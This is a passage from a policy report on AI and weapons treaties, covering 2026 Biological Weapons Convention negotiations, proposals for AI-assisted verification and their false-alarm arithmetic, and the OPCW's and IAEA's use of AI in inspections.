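The United States objected to letting donors other than member states pay into the fund, but did not make clear why. Every other delegation that spoke wanted a wider pool of donors. The Netherlands wanted the European Union to be able to contribute, and warned that the Netherlands was unlikely to give money itself unless this was allowed. India pointed out that the original idea had been to fund the mechanism from members' compulsory contributions, and that supporters had already given this up to seek consensus. Canada and South Africa tried to find a compromise on the fund but had not succeeded when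 the session closed.

#### Sanctions and export controls

Guthrie thinks sanctions and export controls are probably the hardest issue in the talks. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment or materials, while exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a sale might contribute to a weapon. The dispute also concerns sanctions that a state imposes without the Security Council's authority, known at the UN as "unilateral coercive measures".

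India and Norway led the search for a compromise. On 21 August the members agreed on a paragraph that recalls what earlier review conferences had concluded about restrictions on transfers. They also accepted a line urging states not to hamper economic or technological development. They could not agree on the next line, which called for national rules on transfers to be consistent with the convention, "including inter alia Article X".

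Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted to keep the mention of Article X because the passage was about cooperation. France, Germany, Japan and the United States wanted to refer to the convention as a whole. The American delegate argued that naming Article X without Article III, the ban on transferring weapons, would unbalance the text. India reminded them that everyone in the small meeting had been able to accept the wording. Both sides have a point, because "inter alia" leaves room for the other articles, but a reader will still notice the one that is named.

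The quarrel is older than modern AI, but it would arise again if a government withheld a biological design model.

#### Consensus and the annual meeting

On the first day, Meyer set aside the role of consensus in the new bodies and the question of how much the annual meeting should be allowed to do, because opinions on both were too far apart. The next day he set sanctions aside too, but let India begin consultations on them.

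Russia defended consensus most openly on the last day. According to the UN Transcripts record, its delegate asked for brackets, which mark disagreement, around an entire paragraph on the science mechanism because the paragraph's meaning depended on how the consensus principle applied. Germany then asked for brackets around the words "by consensus" in the same paragraph, and Russia went back to the chair's earlier version. Russia also did not accept a phrase that would have let the annual meeting help replace committee members.

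The annual meeting's role in choosing topics may be important for AI. If only review conferences could choose them, a question that arose in 2028 might wait until 2032. A strict consensus rule at every step would add to the problem, because any one government could stop the experts from studying a subject without disputing the science.

#### Who wants what

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks. A week before the August session, ministers from the two countries agreed to cooperate more fully in several forums, including the BWC. The August disputes also involved other governments.

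| Delegation | What it sought or resisted in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Iran | A mention of Article X in the passage on transfers, which it wanted to negotiate as a package |
| Russia | Protection for the consensus principle; attention to its proposal that members report on overseas military laboratories |
| United States | No outside donors to the cooperation fund; it questioned "legally binding" wording on verification |
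| India | Equal treatment of all members in any verification; it also led the talks on sanctions |
| China | At least an acknowledgement of the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, a voluntary code for scientists that the United States wanted to leave out |
| Netherlands | A fund open to the European Union; it also led the talks on verification |

The United States was also the only delegation that did not join an emerging agreement on how to describe the regional and gender balance of the experts. A later attempt at new wording left the paragraph unresolved, as Spain, Panama, Cuba, Togo and Uganda objected to weakening the language on gender, geography or both. Uganda's delegate added that a country with so many outbreaks should be represented when experts discuss them.

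It is hard to blame one bloc. On the science mechanism, Iran accepted several paragraphs after asking for clarification, and Russia praised the facilitators' work. American objections delayed agreement on funding and the choice of experts. AI caused none of the recorded disputes, which is encouraging for the mechanism's supporters, though governments may not yet have started arguing about what the mechanism would study.

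### The last session

At the close of the August session, Meyer said that 93.5 per cent of the text had been agreed, formally or informally. Adding the passages in brackets brought the figure to 98.2 per cent. He compared the work to climbing the Himalaya, where the last steps are the problem. The percentages measure how much text is agreed, so an agreed page about databases counts for far more than the two disputed words "by consensus".

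Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in his farewell speech that the process could implode if members failed to agree in December, though he remained optimistic. He thought failure would put them back where they were in 2021, because nobody would repeat the exercise. Guthrie finds it hard to see what the 2027 review conference could achieve after such a failure, and reports that individual delegates have begun to talk quietly about using another forum.

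The Working Group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and the annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December. Members will choose the dates of the review conference at the annual meeting. As of 4 December 2026, the outcome was still pending.

Even if the session succeeds, the Working Group can only recommend the mechanism, and the members would have to adopt it at the 2027 review conference or an earlier special one. Meyer has urged them to find ways for the review conference to put decisions into effect immediately, so that they don't have to wait for the next one in 2032. On that schedule, the experts could probably send their first annual report in 2028. If the members fail to agree, a government worried about AI could still write a working paper or hold a side event, but the support unit's fourth post will expire in 2027 unless the members renew it separately.

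## Using AI to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons

The proposed science and technology mechanism would advise members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) on what AI can do, but it would not determine whether any of them was secretly making weapons. That requires verification, which means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state complies with a treaty, and the BWC has no system for it. In September 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would lead an effort to build one with AI. American officials have since described tools that would mostly help governments compile declarations, screen orders and notice outbreaks.

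### Why biological weapons are hard to verify

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a state's accounts. This method works poorly for biological weapons, because a few vials of bacteria can quickly grow into a large stock, and a government that plans to break the Biological Weapons Convention need not keep a stock until it wants one. Equipment is weak evidence too, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon.

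Governments have also been reluctant to accept outside inspections. The Georgetown Security Studies Review explains that weapons work often looks the same as legitimate research, that laboratories use proprietary technology, and that staff can clean a laboratory quickly. An inspection could therefore expose a company's secrets and still miss a violation.

The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty and then secretly ran a very large weapons programme, partly in institutes that officially did civilian work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk. Scientists who later studied the outbreak documented at least 66 deaths, while a US official's 2019 speech, *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* (New Paradigms Forum), put the number above 100. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because people do catch anthrax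 that way. Foreign experts argued about the cause until President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military was responsible.

In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty, to check compliance. Under the draft, governments would have had to declare relevant facilities, accept visits to them and admit investigators after a serious allegation. The talks stopped after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined violator and would expose biodefence work and trade secrets.

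Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when the review conference created the Working Group. According to Arms Control Today (2024), Russia's disputed 2022 accusations against the United States and Ukraine helped revive interest.

### What the United States has proposed

In a speech to the General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump promised to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and said he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The passage took up less than two minutes of the 58-minute speech, and the White House published no plan to go with it, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders.

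American diplomats repeated the offer in the First Committee that October, but the wording changed. In the general debate, the United States (2025) spoke of "a U.S.-led AI verification initiative" that other countries could join. On 22 October, the United States (2025) invited other countries to help develop "a suite of trustworthy 21st century tools" for enforcement, verification and implementation. Tools for implementation can be much more modest than a verification system, since anything that helps a government carry out its own duties counts. The US delegation introduced no resolutions that year, so it did not ask the Committee to endorse the idea.

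Five days later, the United States delegation predicted in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements", but called UN efforts to control AI "counterproductive". These positions are compatible if the United States or a group of willing countries runs the system, but they are harder to reconcile with a system that everyone can trust, because many governments would trust only one whose rules they had helped to write.

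The most detailed account came in Geneva on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event beside the BWC's annual meeting. The flyer for it, the United States' *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions, beginning with "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, gave the main speech. According to The Trench, he suggested that AI could:

- improve members' annual declarations and help governments to compile them
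- flag research that might be a problem
- help governments to monitor supply chains, notice a biological incident early and work out who was responsible
- improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA

DiNanno said AI might "possibly support eventual verification measures". In his last paragraph, he called for new thinking on verification but did not connect it with AI. Officials from three other departments then spoke about subjects such as drug development and tracking pandemics. A representative of a non-governmental organization asked how anyone would prepare AI for verification and make sure it worked, but the speakers avoided the question.

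It remains unclear who would run the system, which data it would use, who would pay for it and who would decide whether an alert amounted to a breach. The United States submitted no working paper on the system in 2025. No country appears to have announced that it has joined, and there may be no formal arrangement to join. Britain and South Korea have welcomed Trump's remarks. Germany co-hosted the American event on AI tools in August 2026, but the event was about carrying out the convention, which is broader than verifying compliance with it.

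### What AI could do with each kind of data

*Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), concludes that using AI to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is still largely conceptual. It identifies more immediate uses in laboratory oversight, export controls and reporting. Each proposed use depends on different data and could fail in a different way.

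#### Annual declarations

Since 1987 members have exchanged annual forms called confidence-building measures, covering matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. Some arrive as scanned documents and others as free text, so comparing them is slow. A language model could turn them into one table and list inconsistencies, such as a laboratory that appears one year and is missing the next. Smith and colleagues propose that each government check its own draft this way before submitting it. They describe this as an administrative aid, not an assessment of compliance.

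A model can compare only what governments submit. As of mid-2025, 60 of the 189 members had submitted a declaration every year since 2020, 76 had done so in some years, and 53 had submitted none. Smith and colleagues attribute the gaps more to a lack of staff and continuity than to political resistance. A system that treated missing declarations as suspicious would therefore mostly flag understaffed ministries. It could also miss a state that submitted a consistent declaration but left out a secret laboratory.

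The forms also omit some useful information, which AI therefore cannot find by analysing them. VERTIC, a London organization that specialises in verification, and King's College London mapped hypothetical routes from obtaining an agent to making a weapon, and listed what an observer might notice along each. They compared these signs with the existing forms and found important gaps, as UNIDIR (2026) reports.

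#### Publications and patents

AI could search papers and patents in many languages for research groups whose work is moving towards dangerous experiments. It might also detect when a group stops publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American atomic bomb project partly because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. NTI, which has used machine learning against nuclear proliferation, recommends using AI to look for signs of illicit biological work and is pursuing a pilot project.

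Published research is weak evidence of intent. Even Anthropic, which could see its users' drafts and plans, did not claim that the scientists it reported on meant harm. An AI system that analysed only finished papers would have less evidence to go on. It would also probably flag open countries more often than secretive ones, because scientists in open countries publish more. Someone could also plant false papers or posts to make a rival look guilty, a danger Zanders discusses in The Trench's *Evidence Poisoning*.

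#### Trade and DNA orders

Customs records, export licences and orders for synthetic DNA can look harmless separately, but combining them could reveal a buyer who is assembling a weapons project from many suppliers. RAND (2026), an American research organization, makes this kind of detection central to its strategy against AI-enabled biological attacks. It says no single company, agency or nation could build the shared infrastructure alone.

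Parts of a system for checking compliance already exist. IBBIS, a biosecurity organization, offers an open-source basis for checking DNA orders against dangerous sequences. Smith and colleagues suggest that licensing officials could train a closed AI model to help sort export applications. They would consider denying outsiders access to the tool, because someone might feed it false data or design an application to deceive it. An international system would be more exposed to such manipulation, since the governments being checked would supply some of its data.

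Buyers can hide behind middlemen, as the Russian customer in Anthropic's report tried to do. A government can more simply make the DNA in its own laboratories, which leaves no order to screen.

#### Satellite images

AI can compare thousands of satellite images and point out changes, such as a new building, a second fence or unusual traffic. This works best for large sites, but a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary building. Public-health laboratories that handle dangerous germs also normally have fences and heavy ventilation.

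An unusual image can mislead people who already suspect a state. In February 2003 Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, showed the Security Council a picture of trucks at an Iraqi site he linked to biological weapons, and stressed that such traffic was rare there. After the invasion, American investigators found no stocks of biological weapons in Iraq. An AI system might have correctly flagged the same trucks as unusual, but that would not have shown that Iraq had biological weapons.

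#### Laboratory records

Many laboratories now keep digital records of who enters, what is stored and how the equipment runs. Inspectors still compare much of this data by hand, although drug manufacturers already use AI to detect deviations.

Researchers in Hamburg are developing an AI model to help verify compliance with the ban. It looks for changes in the "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process, which could mean that someone has replaced the strain with one that produces a harmful agent. The researchers also aim to protect the manufacturer's secrets. Their work is at an early stage, and contamination or a legitimate change of strain could presumably cause the same alert. The method also requires the plant's cooperation, so it would make inspections more informative but would not replace them.

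#### Genomes

A pathogen's genome can contain signs of engineering, such as stretches of DNA that laboratories use as tools. An AI model could compare a sample with known genomes and estimate whether someone had altered it. Radical Numerics, a start-up, claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to a Wired article listed by Homeland Security News Wire.

Signs of engineering would not prove a violation, because vaccine researchers routinely alter viruses. A natural strain used as a weapon would show no such signs. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former American policymakers, warns in the same digest that AI could also design agents that escape existing tracing methods. Even a well-studied genome may not settle a dispute. Scientists have had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 since January 2020 and still disagree about where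 the virus came from.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Violations are rare, so most alerts from an AI system would be wrong even if it were quite accurate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of the world's 10,000 relevant facilities are breaking the treaty. The system flags 95 per cent of the facilities in breach (its sensitivity) and clears 95 per cent of the innocent ones (its specificity). It would then flag about 500 innocent facilities and only 9 or 10 in breach.

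On average the system catches 9.5 of the 10 violators. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,990 innocent facilities, or about 499.5. That makes about 509 alerts, of which only 9.5, or 1.9 per cent, are real breaches. In general, if *p* is the share of facilities in breach, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity:

share of alerts that are real = (*s* × *p*) ÷ [(*s* × *p*) + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)]

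When *p* is this small, specificity matters far more than sensitivity.

| System | Breaches flagged | Innocent facilities flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 9.5 | 499.5 | 1.9% |
| 100% sensitivity, 95% specificity | 10 | 499.5 | 2.0% |
| 95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| Two independent checks at 95% and 95%, both of which must flag | 9 | 25 | 27% |

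The last row shows the benefit of combining different kinds of evidence, assuming the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both relied on the same faulty customs record, the improvement would be smaller.

Even the first system would give human inspectors some help in deciding where to look, because an alert raises the chance of a breach from one in 1,000 to about one in 54. But a team that visited one flagged facility a week would need almost ten years to see all 509, and nearly all of them would be innocent. With 99.9 per cent specificity, the same team could finish in under five months. The alerts would accumulate, however, because the BWC has no inspectors to follow them up.

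It would be difficult to show that a real system was that accurate. To be 95 per cent confident that it wrongly flagged fewer than one innocent facility in 1,000, testers would have to run it on about 3,000 facilities known to be innocent, with no false alarms. Confirmed violators are much scarcer, and most of the known programmes are decades old. A government could also learn what the system looked for and avoid it, so the system might become less accurate than it was in tests.

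The worst use of an alert would be as proof in a public accusation. A government with hundreds of false alarms could publicise the ones about its rivals and withhold the ones about its friends, and each accusation would still cite an alert the system had really produced. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate its claims about laboratories in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted in favour. An AI alert would probably have changed few votes, because the two sides did not trust each other's evidence. Article V of the BWC obliges members to consult one another about problems, so a government could begin by asking the other government about an alert in private.

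### Investigating an alleged attack

The same tools would be more reliable after a suspected attack, because investigators would start with one suspicious outbreak instead of 10,000 facilities. If other evidence gave a one in ten chance that the outbreak was deliberate, an alert from a test with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity would raise it to about 68 per cent.

Any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack to the Secretary-General, whose investigation mechanism draws on experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance. The investigating team interviews witnesses, examines patients and collects samples, but it needs the cooperation of the country it visits. In 2013 a team confirmed that someone had used the nerve agent sarin near Damascus, though its task did not include identifying who was responsible. No team has yet investigated a biological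 attack under the mechanism.

Before a mission, AI could compare reports of the outbreak with past ones and help staff judge whether it looked natural. During the mission, it could translate interviews and sort medical records. Laboratories could later use it to compare the pathogen with known strains. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for the United States to invest in AI for this kind of forensic work. A UN team would benefit only if American agencies shared the results.

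An investigation team would need stricter standards than people looking for leads. At least two laboratories should be able to reach the same result, and the team should keep samples so that others can repeat the analysis. Using a model to guess which country made the pathogen would go beyond the team's usual task, and a wrong guess could discredit the rest of its report.

The mechanism might become more important if the BWC negotiations fail. In his reports for CBW Events, Guthrie suggests that governments might then turn to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons in war. Its scope would include investigations of alleged use and scientific advice to support them. The Protocol has no counterpart to the BWC's Article X, so governments would not have to negotiate a cooperation mechanism at the same time.

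### Objections to AI verification

Companies and governments hold much of the best data and have good reasons not to share it. Smith and colleagues point to methods from other sectors that let people compare encrypted records without revealing everything in them. These might reassure a company with trade secrets, but they would not expose a state that kept its weapons laboratory out of the records.

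Opacity may be the more serious problem, because a government cannot answer an accusation if nobody can explain how the system reached it. Designers could make the system show the records behind each alert and leave the decision to people. This would work well for a contradiction between two declarations, which anyone can check, but less well for a score a model derived from thousands of small signals. The BWC also has no body where a government could contest the result. Smith and colleagues warn that, without shared standards for the data and the models, AI could increase disagreement among members.

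Many poorer members lack the computing power and specialists to run such tools, so in practice rich countries would examine poor ones. Cassidy Nelson, a speaker in UNIDIR's *Panelists’ Recommendations*, proposes that members count cloud computing and secure access to AI models as assistance under Article X. That would let more countries check the results themselves. But a country that relied on a foreign company for access could lose it during a dispute in which it needed the tools.

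Some of the resistance comes from fear that AI will replace binding inspections. Smith and colleagues treat Trump's proposal as an example of the recurring hope that technology can replace institutions. The fear is reasonable, since the United States was still questioning "legally binding" wording on verification in August 2026. Supporters of AI tools can reply that members have managed without inspections for half a century, and that a future inspectorate would need better declarations anyway.

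Lentzos (2025) argues in *Statement on Biological Weapons* that AI can supplement declarations, consultation and on-site assessment but cannot replace them. She says governments should define what verification should achieve before they design the tools. The American initiative instead chose AI as the solution before defining the objectives.

### How governments and experts have responded

Britain welcomed the idea warmly but cautiously. Pareja (2025), in *Statement by the United Kingdom*, told the First Committee that the time was "indeed ripe" for an international effort to enforce the convention, but did not mention AI. Other Europeans have contributed more to the practical work, through research in Hamburg and Dutch-led talks on verification in the Working Group.

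China wants compliance to be verified through a treaty mechanism. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador SHEN Jian At the Thematic Debate*, Shen (2025) called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and urged members to prepare to resume multilateral negotiations. He welcomed concrete proposals from all sides and supported exploring improvements to the Secretary-General's mechanism, but did not address the American initiative. His position is awkward for the United States because it ended the last such negotiations.

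Russia seems to have made no public response to the AI proposal. It has long called for a return to the protocol talks, so it would probably object to an American system that bypassed them. It has not pushed for quick progress in the current negotiations. It blocked the agenda of the annual meeting in December 2025, and two months later described the Working Group's discussions as a "first reading" of the text. Meyer firmly rejected that description, according to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026).

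Independent experts disagree about how seriously to take the initiative. NTI called the attention from a head of state "welcome and timely", and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw a "meaningful opportunity" for the treaty. Zanders doubts that Trump had a concrete system in mind. He recalls that a US secretary or under secretary of state had come to BWC meetings three times in 29 years and addressed the official meeting each time, whereas DiNanno spoke at a side event. NTI and Carnegie published their reactions before that event, so unlike Zanders, they could not consider what followed the promise.

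Members may soon be able to pursue the subject in a new group. The Working Group's draft report would create this group, open to all members, to develop measures on compliance and verification. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on almost all of the topics it might discuss. The draft also encourages members to practise verification methods, which in the past has meant mock inspections. Nelson proposes a digital exercise in which teams use AI on public information and trade data to find a simulated violation. The exercise would be easier to organise than a mock inspection, and if it included enough innocent facilities, it would give members a first estimate of how often this use of AI raises false alarms.

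## Assessing AI at the chemical and nuclear agencies

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the chemical and nuclear treaties have inspectors who could follow up an AI system's alert. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) spent 2025 studying AI as both a danger and a tool. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses language models on reports from governments. Both agencies have gone further in using AI for their own inspections than in stopping others from misusing it.

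### How scientific advice works at the OPCW

The OPCW has a standing Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. The Director-General chooses them from governments' nominees, and they serve as individuals. When a subject needs more time or other expertise, the Director-General can set up a temporary working group under the board and include outside experts. The group reports to the board, which decides whether to adopt the report. The Director-General then decides whether to endorse it, and member states can use it in their discussions.

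AI moved slowly through this system at first. The board noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, discussed AI at a workshop in Brazil in 2017 and covered it in a report to members in 2018. From 2024 the pace picked up:

1. In April 2024 the Director-General, Fernando Arias, met ten outside experts for two days. The meeting included IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to AiXist (2025), a non-governmental group.
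2. In May the board heard briefings on machine learning and laboratory automation, among other subjects, and recommended a working group on AI.
3. In July Arias accepted the recommendation, as OPCW (2024) records.
4. The group worked from 1 January to 31 December 2025.
5. Its report appeared in March 2026, 20 months after Arias had agreed to set it up.

The report had only the authority of an expert paper when it appeared. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias told members on 10 March that the board still had to adopt the report and that he would then have to endorse it. He had put it online anyway so that governments could start discussing it.

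Twenty months is slow given how fast AI changes, but it is quick for disarmament. BWC members have been negotiating since 2023 over whether to create a scientific body, whereas Arias could start a working group without consensus. The politics were also easier, with the European Union and the United States paying for the group's work and China hosting one of its meetings. However, governments don't have to act on advice produced this way.

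### The working group on AI

The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Board member Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired it, and Hajar Mousannif was vice-chair. It met in person three times, met online every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. Its task was to work out how AI affects the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), including what might reveal misuse and which tools were ready for the OPCW to use.

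Four subgroups covered chemical synthesis and automation; data; prediction and detection; and training. The members reached their findings by consensus. Their final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes 16 recommendations.

| Area | Recommendations | What the OPCW would do |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1–2 | Follow developments in AI and automated laboratories |
| Outreach | 3–6 | List the companies that sell synthesis-planning tools, work with developers and journals, and draw up warning signs of misuse |
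| Verification | 7–9 | Use AI to process declarations, look for anomalies and identify chemicals |
| Readiness and training | 10–14 | Hire AI specialists, train inspectors in simulations, build a secure chatbot and map possible new threats |
| Capacity building | 15–16 | Train governments, and pair members that have AI expertise with members that lack it |

Half of the recommendations, numbers 7 to 14, are mainly about the OPCW's own use of AI, partly because the OPCW has no legal mandate to govern the misuse of AI. The group acknowledges this limit but thinks the organization could help in other ways, such as by contributing to certification standards for chemical AI tools.

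*Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026), a presentation of the group's results, describes the analysis as purely scientific and leaves political questions to the Director-General and member states. That probably helped 15 people from 14 countries to agree, but it also means the group did not say who should make a software company act on its advice.

### Where chemical AI tools create risk

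The group worried about models that predict a chemical's properties, software that plans how to make the chemical, and automated laboratories.

A property model uses a molecule's structure to estimate how poisonous it would be or how easily it would evaporate. Drug companies use such models to discard dangerous candidates before making them. Others could use the same predictions to look for poisons, as researchers showed by reversing a drug-discovery model.

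These predictions can be accurate for ordinary chemicals. The group cites a system that reached an average balanced accuracy of 87 per cent on nine toxicity tests covering 190,000 chemicals. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful chemicals the system flags and the share of harmless ones it clears. Repeating the animal tests gave the same answer about 81 per cent of the time. The two percentages measure different things, so they don't prove that the software is better than the animal tests. They are also a poor guide to how well it would work on nerve agents, for which there is much less public data to learn from.

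Synthesis-planning software works backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and suggests a series of reactions. It can replace some of the experience that chemists build up over years. Some companies offer it with little or no check on who the customer is, and people can run open-source versions on their own computers.

Automated laboratories could take over some of the physical work as well. In a "cloud laboratory", a customer sends instructions over the internet and robots run the experiment. In a "self-driving" laboratory, AI also chooses the next experiment. A RAND study that the group cites identified 15 organizations running cloud laboratories. Their customers never handle the chemicals, so an investigator who looks only for suspicious purchases might miss these customers. But the laboratory can see what a customer orders and can refuse the order.

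The group concludes that prediction tools make it "increasingly feasible" for people with little chemical training to identify new toxic substances. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on reviews of what the tools can do, not on a trial that measured what untrained people achieved with them. Software also does not remove the need for ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains, which the group lists among the traditional obstacles to making a poison.

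A case that did not involve AI shows how close drug research can come to poisons. In February 2026 five European governments said their investigations had found that Alexei Navalny was poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South and Central American frog. Russia denies responsibility for his death. Chemists began making epibatidine in laboratories in the 1990s, hoping to develop a painkiller, but gave up because a useful dose was too close to a dangerous one. Arias told the governments that the treaty's purpose-based definition covers such a use, whatever the toxin's origin.

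#### Warning signs of misuse

The group wants the OPCW to draw up a list of warning signs that national authorities could use. Its examples include unusual patterns of questions on a synthesis platform, sensitive requests through anonymous connections, and the rapid design of new ingredients for no clear commercial reason. Experts from member states would help refine the list in workshops.

An honest company could show several of these signs. A drug company, for example, designs new compounds quickly and has good reason to hide its work from competitors. The list would therefore be more useful for deciding which customers to ask about their work than for deciding which ones to block.

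The OPCW would not see most signs of misuse itself, because they appear in the records of software companies and cloud laboratories. The group suggests that these companies could verify customers' identities, filter requests for prohibited chemicals and test models for dangerous abilities before release. The OPCW can only try to persuade companies to take these steps, but a government could compel those on its territory. The CWC already requires governments to criminalize helping someone produce a chemical weapon.

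### What the OPCW wants AI to do

#### Reading declarations

About 90 states send the OPCW regular declarations about their chemicals and plants. They arrive in six languages and range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third of the states use non-standard formats, including handwriting, so staff have to type in the data. The group proposes a system that would work in four steps:

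1. Software turns the document into text and translates it, while the OPCW keeps the original unchanged.
2. A model picks out the relevant information, such as the name and quantity of a chemical, and puts it in a table.
3. An expert compares the table with the original, corrects it and approves it.
4. The system stores the approved record in a searchable database, with a log of every change.

The OPCW could then find mismatches between trade declarations more easily. If one member declares that it exported 50 tonnes of a listed chemical and the buyer declares 30, somebody should find out what happened to the other 20. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that a shipment left in December and arrived in January. Software can find the mismatch, but a person still has to ask the two governments about it.

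The expert check protects governments from an AI model's mistakes, but it also limits how much time the system can save. People who review hundreds of nearly perfect records may begin to approve them without looking properly. The group recommends starting with a small, closely supervised pilot, which would show whether checking the records takes less time than typing them did.

#### Identifying unknown chemicals

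Inspectors usually identify a substance by measuring its spectrum, a pattern that works rather like a fingerprint, and looking for a match in a library. This fails if the substance is not in the library. One AI model can predict a molecule's spectrum from its structure, so that the library can include substances nobody has made. Another can suggest which molecule produced a measured spectrum.

Predicted spectra could help identify the nerve agents that members added to the treaty's lists in 2020, about which there is little public information, as well as weapons that don't exist yet. But a predicted spectrum is only an estimate, and a laboratory would have to confirm any identification before anyone used it to accuse a government.

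The group considers such confirmation essential and wants the OPCW to test models with its designated laboratories, which independently analyse its samples. Outside checks are also needed because Keunhong Jeong, who led one of the four subgroups, is an author of several of the nerve agent studies that the report cites. Such overlap is hard to avoid in so small a field.

An attacker could also try to design a dangerous compound whose spectrum the software would mistake for that of a harmless one. Combining instruments that measure different properties would make this harder, because the compound would have to appear harmless on every instrument.

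Recommendation 14 proposes using AI to map unknown chemicals related to existing chemical weapons and new ways to make them. The map would show the OPCW what to prepare for, but it would also be very useful to an attacker, so the OPCW would need to decide who could see it before work began.

#### The research challenge

The OPCW also funded outside research through its AI Research Challenge, which Britain supported. Four teams worked on their projects during 2025:

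- The University of Alberta in Canada took on *Developing AI-powered chemical language models to predict novel toxic compounds* (2025), which is meant to produce a reference library of known and unknown chemical weapons.
- The Dutch research organisation TNO worked on *Developing AI-based models for automatic identification of scheduled chemicals* (2025), that is, chemicals on the treaty's lists, and on tracing where they came from.
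- The Korea Military Academy chose *Building a big data repository of organophosphorus compound toxicities and vapour pressures* (2025), covering the chemical family that includes most nerve agents.
- Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory used mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by breaking them up and weighing the pieces, to look for signatures that would help to compare samples of chemical weapons.

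The teams were due to report by the end of 2025, and OPCW staff would then decide which ideas to develop. In March 2026 the working group still wrote that the results "will provide" information, and it gave no accuracy figures for the projects. The challenge therefore shows which uses of AI interest the OPCW, but not yet whether they work. The Canadian project also shows how hard the dual-use problem is, because the OPCW is funding the kind of prediction that its own experts worry about.

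A separate working group on chemical forensics, which had a subgroup on machine learning, finished its mandate at the end of 2025. Arias said in March that the group was preparing its final report.

#### Conferences

Morocco and the OPCW held a conference on AI and the CWC in Rabat in October 2024, with 190 participants from 46 member states. It covered risks as well as benefits and, according to OPCW (2025), highlighted the need to make the benefits available to every region, which is important to members without AI industries of their own. In June 2026 the OPCW devoted its annual workshop in Seoul to AI for the first time, according to Indian Chemical News' *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (2026).

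At a meeting in Shanghai, Arias stressed the need to assess the risk that non-state actors might misuse AI, according to DGE Europe's *Shanghai convened experts on AI and chemical safety*. The OPCW's members have a standing working group on terrorism, which could discuss the proposed warning signs without the need for a new body.

### AI in nuclear safeguards

The IAEA uses safeguards to check that governments have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. AI is well suited to the parts of this work that involve reading documents and examining images.

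#### Documents

The OPCW working group studied the IAEA's document system as a model for its own. The IAEA's safeguards department has begun using language models to turn paper reports into digital text and to extract information from electronic ones. It also has a chatbot that translates, transcribes and summarises. Both systems run on computers without an internet connection.

The agency strictly requires the software to preserve what a state wrote, including any mistakes. If an AI model corrected a typing error in a quantity of uranium, it could remove a discrepancy that an inspector needed to see. A confidence score helps staff find passages the software may have misread, and people make all decisions that matter for verification.

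The working group also learned from the agency that, to control quality, staff should test such a system on documents whose contents they already know and set an error rate above which they carry out a wider review.

#### Surveillance images

The IAEA has more than a thousand cameras in nuclear plants, many of them pointed at areas where workers handle spent fuel, which contains plutonium. Most of the pictures show nothing happening. The agency has traditionally aimed to detect the diversion of spent fuel within about three months, and a camera that took a picture every ten minutes would produce 12,960 of them in 90 days.

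Machine learning can help to find the few pictures that matter:

1. A camera in a tamper-evident housing takes pictures at set intervals and adds a digital signature to each, so that the agency can tell if somebody has altered it.
2. The agency collects the pictures during an inspection or receives them through a secure connection.
3. Review software checks the signatures and marks pictures in which part of the scene has changed.
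4. An image-recognition model, trained on labelled pictures, looks for important objects, such as the heavy casks that carry spent fuel. It can ignore a change in the lighting or a worker walking past.
5. An inspector looks at the marked pictures and compares them with the movements that the plant's operator has declared.
6. If a cask moved without a declaration, the inspector asks the operator for an explanation and may measure the fuel again.

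The third step does not require machine learning, and inspectors used simple change detection long before modern AI. Newer models help in the fourth step because they can distinguish a cask from a shadow. In a 2022 publication on AI, the IAEA listed surveillance recordings among the data that machine learning could help it review.

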